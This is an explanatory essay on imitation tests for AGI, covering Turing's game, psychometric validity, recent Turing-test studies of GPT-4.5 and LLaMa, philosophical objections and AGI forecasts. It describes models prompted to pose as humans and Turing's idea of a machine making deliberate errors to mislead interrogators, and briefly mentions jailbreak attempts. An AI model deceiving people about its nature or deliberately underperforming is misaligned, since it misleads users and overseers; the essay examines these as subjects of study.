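# Imitation Tests for AGI: Why They Persist and What Should Replace Them

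## What is an imitation test, and what makes a test valid?

A machine passes an imitation test if human judges cannot tell its behavior from a person's. The best known is the Turing test, which goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much newer idea. The term usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, though definitions differ. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so people have often used imitation tests in bets, forecasts and public claims that AGI is close or already here.

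Language models have passed the Turing test, but few researchers treat that as proof of AGI. What would count as proof now matters in practice, because Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into a contract and AI companies' safety policies tie safeguards to capability levels that someone has to judge. Psychologists have argued for about a century over what a test score shows about the test-taker, and the problem with imitation tests is easier to explain in their terms than in those of AI research.

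### Turing's game

The first version of the game has three human players and no machine. A man (player A) and a woman (player B) sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. They answer by teleprinter, a typewriter wired to another typewriter, so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought she would probably do best by telling the truth, though saying that she is the real woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing.

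Next a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. Later in the paper, he gives B's part to a man. The version most people know today leaves out sex. A judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a human, and has to say which is the computer.

Restricting the game to text keeps looks, voice and physical skill out of it. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for "its inability to shine in beauty competitions". The interrogator can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition problem and a chess position. Players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot demand a practical demonstration.

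Turing proposed the game because he thought the question "Can machines think?" was hopeless as it stood. Answering it would first require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. The game also ends in a tally of opinions, and Turing imagined using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. But while people may dispute for ever whether a machine thinks, the organisers of the game know whether X is the machine, so they can tell when a judge is wrong.

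Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would name the right player at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to store about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes, some six thousand times what the Manchester computer of his day could hold. They would fool interrogators in at least three games out of ten, but interrogators might still do better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 70 per cent was Turing's guess about the end of the century, though later readers can easily mistake it for a pass mark. His standard for playing well was whether interrogators went wrong as often with the machine as they did when the game was played between a man and a woman, and he gave no figure for how often that was.

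Turing took the most trouble over an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing described this as a denial of "the validity of our test". He replied that, by Jefferson's standard, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. In practice, people follow a polite convention that everyone thinks, and they rely on behaviour. This is a good argument for accepting behaviour as evidence, but a much weaker one for thinking that a few minutes of typed conversation provides enough behaviour, or the right kind.

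### Imitation and skill

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its extreme accuracy in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would not attempt to give the right answers, and would instead make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator.

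Any examiner would mark 105621 wrong in an arithmetic exam, whoever gave the answer. In the imitation game, the same answer may well help a machine, because people make that kind of mistake and take about that long over it. A test of skill has a standard independent of the judges, such as an answer key, whether a bridge stands up, or whether a program runs, and more skill earns a higher score. An imitation test only compares the machine with humans, so a machine can fail by being too good as well as by being too weak.

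In an imitation test, judges decide who or what produced the responses they are given. Other tests can use judges too, but an examiner grading an essay decides how good it is. Turing blurred this distinction when he likened his game to the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner in a viva already knows that the candidate is human and is listening for understanding. A sharp interrogator in the imitation game might probe in the same way, and the machine would then need real skill to keep up. But the verdict would record only that the interrogator had picked the wrong player, and an interrogator who spent five minutes on the weather could return the same verdict.

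Turing also saw that a machine might think and still fail his game. A man pretending to be a machine would be given away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could in fact play the game well. He was therefore prepared to draw a conclusion from success but not from failure, so the test's validity depends on what success shows.

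### The origin of "AGI"

The first known use of the term AGI is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Its author, Mark Gubrud, worried about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would affect the balance between great powers. By artificial general intelligence he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle.

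The word spread by another route. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book in about 2002 on AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. It was provisionally titled "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The alternative "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that everyone else's AI was weak. Goertzel liked that the new term echoed the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical dimension psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations among different ability tests. He also acknowledged that no real system is ever totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

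The book's description of AGI differs from Gubrud's. It calls for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and for the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created. A system might replace most office workers with very little self-understanding, or learn to solve new problems readily and still be useless in a factory. A test built for one description could therefore pass a system that fails the other. Legg went on to Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper, published about a quarter of a century after he proposed the name, states that there is still "no clear framework" for measuring progress toward AGI.

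### What a score is a score of

Suppose an employer gives a vocabulary test to adults who arrived in the country two years ago, and treats the results as a measure of intelligence. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. Here, the construct is intelligence. Constructs cause trouble when nobody can observe them directly. The employer sees only which words each person knows, and has to infer intelligence from that.

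A vocabulary test looks like a test of intelligence because clever people often know a lot of words, and hard words sound clever. Psychologists call this face validity, the degree to which a test appears to measure what it is meant to measure. In this case the appearance has some basis. Ortiz and Cehelyk (2023), in *The Bilingual Is Not Two Monolinguals of Same Age*, note that vocabulary showed the strongest relationship to general intelligence in early testing, which is one reason testers kept confusing intelligence with knowledge of English.

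The test may also be reliable, meaning that people get nearly the same scores when they take it again. This matters because a score that varies at random cannot measure anything well. But an immigrant who does not know the word "girandole" this week will probably not know it next week either, so consistent scores do not show what the test measures.

A high vocabulary score may reflect years of contact with the language rather than intelligence. In *The Polish vocabulary size test*, Fokin, Płużyczka and Golovin (2025) tried out a two-minute online test of how many Polish words people recognise. Native speakers averaged 75,125 words and non-native speakers 7,165, a roughly tenfold gap that clearly doesn't reflect a tenfold difference in intelligence. Older native speakers also tended to know more words (a correlation of about 0.5), as we would expect if scores rise with exposure.

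Broader intelligence tests have the same problem. During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes led the testing of American recruits and sorted foreign-born men by how long they had lived in the United States. Ortiz and Cehelyk recount that average mental age (the age at which a typical child does equally well) rose with length of residence, by about two years across the groups. Only men who had lived there for at least sixteen years averaged in the normal range, above the range that testers then labelled "feeble-minded". Ortiz and Cehelyk take this as strong evidence that the tests measured exposure to English and American life. But Yerkes did not follow the same men over time, so his figures alone cannot rule out that those who stayed differed from those who left. He raised that possibility himself, though he thought the number of successful immigrants who returned to Europe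 weakened it. Exposure is the better explanation, but he left the question open.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct. The employer's interpretation of the recent immigrants' scores has very little of it, and the fault lies more in that interpretation than in the list of words. NCME defines validity in terms of a specific interpretation of scores for a given use, so one test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Fokin and colleagues designed their test to measure vocabulary and language proficiency, so the large gap between native and non-native speakers counts in its favour, though it would be a reason to discard the scores if the goal were to measure intelligence.

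The employer might reply that the test works because people with high scores do well in the job. Job performance is then the criterion, an outcome outside the test that the scores are meant to predict. If the job consists of answering letters in English, the scores may predict performance very well, and the employer has a decent case for using the test to hire. But that would not show that the test measures intelligence. Ortiz and Cehelyk argue more generally that a test of something necessary for success will predict success, and that it is a mistake to read the result as a sign of innate quality.

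Finally, to decide whom to reject, the employer needs a cut score, which is the lowest passing score. A cut score of 25,000 words would fail every non-native speaker in the Polish data, since the highest of them reached 23,394. The researchers had already removed non-native speakers with implausibly high scores, so some might pass in practice. A cut score of 25,000 is exact and easy for a computer to apply, but that doesn't make it better evidence that the people below it are unintelligent.

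Such readings have done harm. The psychologist Henry Goddard once tested a young immigrant at Ellis Island through an interpreter. The interpreter protested that he could not have answered the questions himself when he first came to America, but Goddard still classed the young man as "defective". Schools made similar mistakes on a larger scale. According to *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* (2025), a paper on a test for multilingual children, non-native pupils who took language-heavy intelligence tests became overrepresented in special education.

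A vocabulary test may underestimate an immigrant who has had too little exposure to the language, but the Turing test may overestimate a language model, which has had more exposure to written conversation than any human. The Turing test has high face validity, because talking with something that answers like a person feels much like meeting a mind. Whether it is reliable depends on whether a new panel of judges would reach the same verdict. Turing named no criterion outside the game for checking its results, and the nearest thing to a cut score in his paper is a comparison with a man pretending to be a woman. A test designed for AGI would face the same demands, starting with a choice between Gubrud's construct and Goertzel's. Whatever the test, concluding from a score that a system is AGI would require justification.

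## What did language models show when they passed the Turing test?

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text. The best evidence that they can pass the Turing test comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), a University of California San Diego study that tested AI systems against human players. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 what sort of person to be, judges picked it as the human, over the real person, in 73 per cent of games.

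An earlier study used a simpler version of the test, in which the judge talks to one party and says whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, though they recognised real humans more often. The three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

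### The experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to the human and machine witnesses on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app. After at most five minutes, she picked the witness she thought was human, rated her confidence and gave a reason. A typical conversation was eight messages long. The researchers preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses beforehand, and they analysed 1,023 games.

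The machine was GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt. The minimal prompt stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included information a human player would have, such as recent news and how the game worked. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this character after trying five prompts on seven models, and they used it only with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa.

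They measured a system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. A system passed if its win rate was not significantly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Such a rule would also pass a machine whose judges weren't paying attention, so ELIZA served as a check, and both groups of judges did clearly better than chance against it. The five-minute games gave these win rates:

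| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed in both groups, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the humans it played against.

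Five minutes is not long to question two witnesses at once, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, so both passed. ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. Because both the model and the time limit changed, it is unclear which explains the drop from GPT-4.5's 73 per cent.

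### How the judges decided

Turing imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. The interrogators in this study made small talk in 61 per cent of games, probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half, and asked whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

The judges' reasons followed the same pattern. They most often cited linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and then the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Some reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most often right when they relied on how directly a witness handled questions, or on something the witness didn't know. Ignorance had become a sign of being human, so giving a wrong sum, as in Turing's sample dialogue, would still help a machine pass.

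Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few interrogators tried either, and those who did may just have been more skilled. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models find such questions easy because their training text is full of people describing what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on their face.

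### What the score depends on

GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both prompts, yet its win rate was 73 per cent with one and 36 per cent with the other. Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts, because every machine needs some instructions and a language model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine passed, but it gives much less support for treating the score as a measure of intelligence, since the score fell by about half when the researchers removed a description of a shy young person who uses slang. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human would take.

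That reading is harder to reconcile with the bottom of the table, where GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that mostly picks out keywords and turns the user's statements into questions. A test that cannot separate those two is a poor test of intelligence. Some judges may have been careless, but others judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like a modern chatbot, and ELIZA did not.

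The result also depends on who judges. By the study's rule, both models with the minimal prompt passed with the Prolific judges and failed with the undergraduates. The students judged more accurately with nearly every line of questioning, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. GPT-4.5 with the persona, however, beat the human witnesses in both groups.

Sample size explains part of that reversal. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of its 76 Prolific games, or 42 per cent, which is too few games to rule out that the judges were guessing. At the same rate over about 110 games, it would have failed. If a machine passes whenever the judges are not shown to be better than chance, it can pass more easily in a small experiment. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish version of the test, judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, and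 the model passed. They would have had to be right in about 24 of those 36 games for an ordinary significance test to rule out guessing. The near-even split suggests that the judges were struggling, but it doesn't show whether the model imitated people well or the judges were poor at telling the difference.

Judges do better in other settings. Their accuracy was about 72 per cent in the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where the AI participants wrote messages more than three times as long as people's. The largest model in that study was the easiest to spot. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 73 per cent for spoken dialogue.

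The sharpest contrast comes from a New Zealand study, *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), which set no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed elsewhere because the time limits were short. Their data give this little support, since interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games, and Jones and Bergen's models also passed in fifteen-minute games. The model and the prompt seem likelier causes. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in at most two sentences, and to seldom ask anything back, which is nearly the opposite of the character that worked in San Diego. This explanation remains a guess because nobody has tried both prompts on one model under the same conditions.

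Temtsin and colleagues also ran the comparison Turing proposed, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. In the fifteen-minute study, they were wrong 59 per cent of the time with GPT-5 and 56 per cent with LLaMa. The two experiments used different people, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that the San Diego models would have failed by Turing's own standard.

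If the Turing test measured how closely a machine resembles people, the best possible score would be 50 per cent, because judges would be unable to find any difference. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time, so judges did find a difference. If they had all reversed their choices, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that humans differ in this respect too, and that one of two real people may well strike judges as more human than the other. They add that their human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

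Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and of an AI. GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a human better than many people do, and ELIZA was sometimes taken for a human because it didn't match their idea of an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, as judges conceive of it, more directly than intelligence, and that its results may change as people's expectations of machines change. This reading fits the data best. It also means that a future model could score lower without having lost any ability, because judges had learned what to look for.

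### Could a mindless machine pass?

Philosophers were arguing over what passing the Turing test would prove long before any machine passed it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

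The most popular reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can say that he now contains a second subsystem that does understand it. Searle objects that their only reason for believing this is that he can pass the Turing test, when the dispute is over whether passing the test shows understanding.

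Others propose putting the computer inside a robot that can see and act. *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* defends a "Total Turing Test" that covers robotic as well as verbal abilities. The paper argues that it is immune to Searle's argument, though even this test could not guarantee a mind. Searle disagrees that it is immune, because he would still be shuffling symbols if some of them came from a camera and others moved the robot's legs.

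Turing's defence that we also judge other people by their behaviour appears in Searle's paper as the "other minds" reply. Searle responds that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do. That seems right, but his argument counts equally against every test of behaviour, including a medical exam or a year's trial in a job, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them to the Turing test. His argument also matters for AGI only if the definition requires understanding in Searle's sense. Gubrud's definition did not, since he cared about whether a machine could run the factory.

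Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, a number that is enormous but finite. A team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible, and stores them. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, chooses one at random and types its next line. The machine could keep up a sensible conversation for the full hour, but Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits all the cleverness to the programmers.

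No real machine could pass an hour-long test the way Block's does, because it would have to store too many replies. If a judge has only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, four turns require about a trillion stored replies, and twenty-seven turns require more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't hurt Block's argument, because a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies to Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence.

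Language models are not lists of stored conversations, and Block accepted that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own. But his worry that a machine might only relay other people's intelligence still partly applies. He describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is. When a model trained on thousands of people's accounts of being in love answers a question about it, some of what impresses the judge may likewise have come from those people. An unfamiliar problem would be a better test, but few of the San Diego interrogators set one.

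### Questions only a body could answer

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, thought the test was too hard. He describes an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Two philosophers there agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and bats fail because the test is for flying like a seagull. French thought the Turing test was similarly a test for thinking like a human.

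French expected machines without human experience to fail if they were asked what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on unconscious associations. For example, an interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugly" is for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star, or how dry leaves rate as hiding places. The interrogator first puts fifty or a hundred such questions to a sample of people, then picks as human whichever witness comes closer to their average answers. French believed that a computer could acquire the right associations only by living as people do.

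Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine to answer some of French's questions. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, he took the web pages containing "bear" and "teddy" and counted how many had a word starting with "Flu" near "bear". He found 421 out of 508,833. The same method gave 4 out of 21,682 for an accountant in a film and 1 out of 12,216 for a glamorous actress. On a ten-point scale, these shares became 10, 2 and 1, the same order as French's own intuitions. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the scale automatically gave the lowest share a 1 and the highest a 10, and the actress's rating rests on a single page. Teddy bears called Fluffy probably also raised the first count. Still, Turney showed that text alone carries some of the associations that French thought required a body.

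Language models have since taken that idea much further, and two of them passed a fifteen-minute test without ever having had a physical experience such as hiding in a pile of leaves. French's prediction has failed for ordinary judges. It might still hold for the judge he had in mind, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators did not bring a hundred ratings from a survey. His seagull argument has held up better. Turney agreed with him that a truly alien intellect would fail the test, and GPT-4.5's low score under the minimal prompt suggests that a capable machine can fail because of its manner. French also believed, as Turing did, that any machine able to pass would have to be intelligent, and this is now the most doubtful part of his view.

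### A pass as evidence

The philosopher James Moor had already suggested a way to keep the test without that assumption. In *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976), he treated passing as inductive evidence of thinking, not a definition of it. We rely on the same kind of evidence when we conclude from people's behaviour that they think. Such conclusions can be revised. If someone opened up a machine that had passed and found Block's list of conversations, we could withdraw the conclusion that it thinks without calling the test worthless. Searle similarly grants that we would credit a convincingly human robot with a mind, "pending some reason not to".

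Moor's defence is the best of the replies, but it makes the value of a pass depend on the facts. Evidence favours a hypothesis only so far as it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the notation of probability, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is AGI by

P(pass | AGI) / P(pass | not AGI).

LLaMa-3.1, which hardly anyone would call AGI, passed at both five and fifteen minutes. This suggests that a system well short of AGI can have a high chance of passing. The chance that an AGI would pass is uncertain, since even a far more capable system might fail if nobody told it to make mistakes and use slang. The two chances may be similar, in which case a pass should barely change anyone's mind about whether a system is AGI.

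The same result is strong evidence for a narrower hypothesis. Jones and Bergen conclude that available models can take a person's place in a short typed conversation without the other party noticing, and they cite fraud and manipulation as reasons to care. Prompting the model to adopt a persona doesn't weaken that argument, because a fraudster can do the same.

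## Why do imitation tests persist?

The Loebner Prize, funded by Hugh Loebner, ran as an annual Turing test for chatbots from 1991 to 2018, although many AI researchers despised it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, offered a mock prize to anyone who could stop it. People have also used imitation tests to settle bets and to date the arrival of AGI. Most of their practical reasons for doing so would hold even if the tests did not measure intelligence at all.

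### A contest that anyone could judge

In a typical Loebner contest, the program that seemed most human to the judges won a few thousand dollars. The judges included a philosopher, a barrister and, in 2014, the television presenter James May. Neither the judges nor people who read about the result needed to understand how the programs worked or have a theory of intelligence. The test's face validity impressed specialists too. Discover (1992) reported that many computer experts considered the Turing test one of the best measures of computer intelligence so far.

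The contest was also cheap enough for Loebner to hold it in his apartment in 2004 and 2005. It produced a winner every year, since the most human-like program always won, and a winner makes an easy news story. No program ever won the $25,000 Loebner offered for one that judges could not tell from a human.

Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The organisers of the first contest limited each conversation to one subject because, as *Discover* explained, no program could handle a free-ranging discussion. The winner, PC Therapist, took "whimsical conversation", where a reply that makes no sense can pass for a joke. When Shieber asked its programmer for questions that would unmask it, every suggestion broke the rules. One judge mistook a human for a program, reasoning that nobody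 could know so much about Shakespeare.

The organisers lengthened the conversations from two or three minutes to 25 by 2010. They lifted the limit on subjects in 1995, but Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, quotes his complaint that the game "relies solely on the ability to fool people". Lecture notes from the University of Rochester suggest that this can be so easy because the public expects computers to be literal-minded, so a frivolous answer seems human. The lecturer concludes that the test needs a rule about who may judge. Such a rule would probably improve the verdicts, but it would also make the contest less appealing.

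### Kurzweil's bet with Kapor

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to a charity the winner chooses. Kapor argued that computers don't understand subtle human experiences and emotions. Kurzweil expected that reverse-engineering the brain would produce programs that think like people. They might never have agreed on a definition of intelligence, but the bet only required them to agree on an event that would settle it.

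Kurzweil (2002) sets out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee with one member from each side of the bet and a neutral third member picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils.

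These rules leave much less room for tricks than five minutes of small talk, but luck would still play a large part. Suppose the computer is such a good imitator that each judge's ranking is random. Its median rank will be 3 or 4 half the time, which is always enough. A median of 2 is enough in another sixteenth of cases, when two foils do no better. The computer therefore meets the ranking condition with probability

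1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16,

and a perfect imitator would fail about 44 per cent of the time on this condition alone. A session consists of at least three such trials, but the general rules don't state how many the computer must win. Kurzweil can also call for more than one session before the deadline if he finds the money, and each would give a computer another chance.

In 2014, the organiser of a contest in Britain announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad grammar and ignorance, and it convinced 33 per cent of the judges. In an essay that Integral Options (2014) reposted, Kurzweil complained, correctly in Goostman's case, of "premature announcements", but he still held that the test, with the right rules, was the right way to assess human-level intelligence. Believers in the Turing test can answer any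 doubtful pass by asking for stricter rules, which helps explain why the test persists despite bad results.

Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

### Two dates for AGI

Forecasters, like gamblers, need a clear event, because otherwise nobody can score their predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", without defining it. Lee (2026) asks in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") how anyone will score the prediction a year later. A Turing test seems to solve this problem.

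Metaculus's two main questions about the arrival of AGI both include an imitation test. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) requires the system to pass a test of the kind that would win the $25,000 Loebner Prize. The system must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and a reading test built around ambiguous pronouns.

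Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* drops the word "weakly" and sets harder conditions. Manifold's copy of the question, on a prediction market that uses play money, lists four things that a "single unified software system" must be able to do:

- "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine;
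- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from instructions written for people, once someone has equipped it with a suitable robot body;
- answer at least 75 per cent of questions correctly in every subject of a large question-and-answer dataset, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

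Metaculus has since changed the question-and-answer requirement. In the copied version, the question could be settled by a public demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of a three-person committee. A company's statement could therefore be enough for the forecast to record "general AI" as achieved, even if no one had held the two-hour test.

The median forecasts on Metaculus have moved a good deal in two years:

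| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | no figure |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| November 2026 | no figure | 15 April 2030 |

In the most recent pair of forecasts, which Metaculus displayed side by side, general AI comes more than three years after weakly general AI. Writers could call either one AGI in a headline and quote whichever date suits their argument. The forecast for general AI is also highly uncertain, with its middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036.

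A different kind of criterion can shift the date much further. Lee also describes LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP defined AGI as a system that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median date was 2050. The panel and the Metaculus users are different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap between their forecasts.

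Forecasts also depend on which Turing test is used. In October 2025, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI, whose criteria include a Turing test, in October 2027. The median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029. By these forecasts, a system could count as "weakly general" about a year and a half before any system passed the longer test.

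From January 2025 to June 2026, Metaculus forecasts kept weakly general AI about two years away, even though AI improved greatly. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the question's four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. But nobody awards the Loebner Prize anymore, and a separate Metaculus question about the same $25,000 award, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Forecasters may therefore have been predicting, in part, whether anyone would stage a suitable test. The dates alone can't show how much this mattered, because forecasters may also have doubted that models could pass, or answered with their own idea of AGI in mind.

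The post's point about adversarial judges is still one of the better reasons to keep a Turing test on the list. Developers can train a model towards a fixed set of questions, and the questions may leak into its training data. A fixed set also becomes less useful once models answer nearly all of it correctly. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When a judge makes up questions during the test, developers can't train the model on them in advance.

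That advantage only helps if the judge uses it, and few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators did. Developers can also prepare for judges, much as Jones and Bergen did by testing prompts beforehand.

### Coffee, degrees and jobs

Several later proposals replace conversation with practical tasks. In the coffee test, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen, the machine, the coffee and a mug, and makes a cup of coffee. Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the other students and earn a degree. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

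All of these tests require a machine to do something humans do, but none is an imitation test, because the machine doesn't have to pass for human. The householder can know that a robot made the coffee. An examiner marks the robot student's answers right or wrong, and an employer judges whether the work is good enough. Humans define the task or the standard, but a machine can do better than a human without failing. Like Turing's game, these tests have face validity, since everyone knows what a degree or a job is, but that familiarity doesn't show that a robot with a degree can do everything a graduate can.

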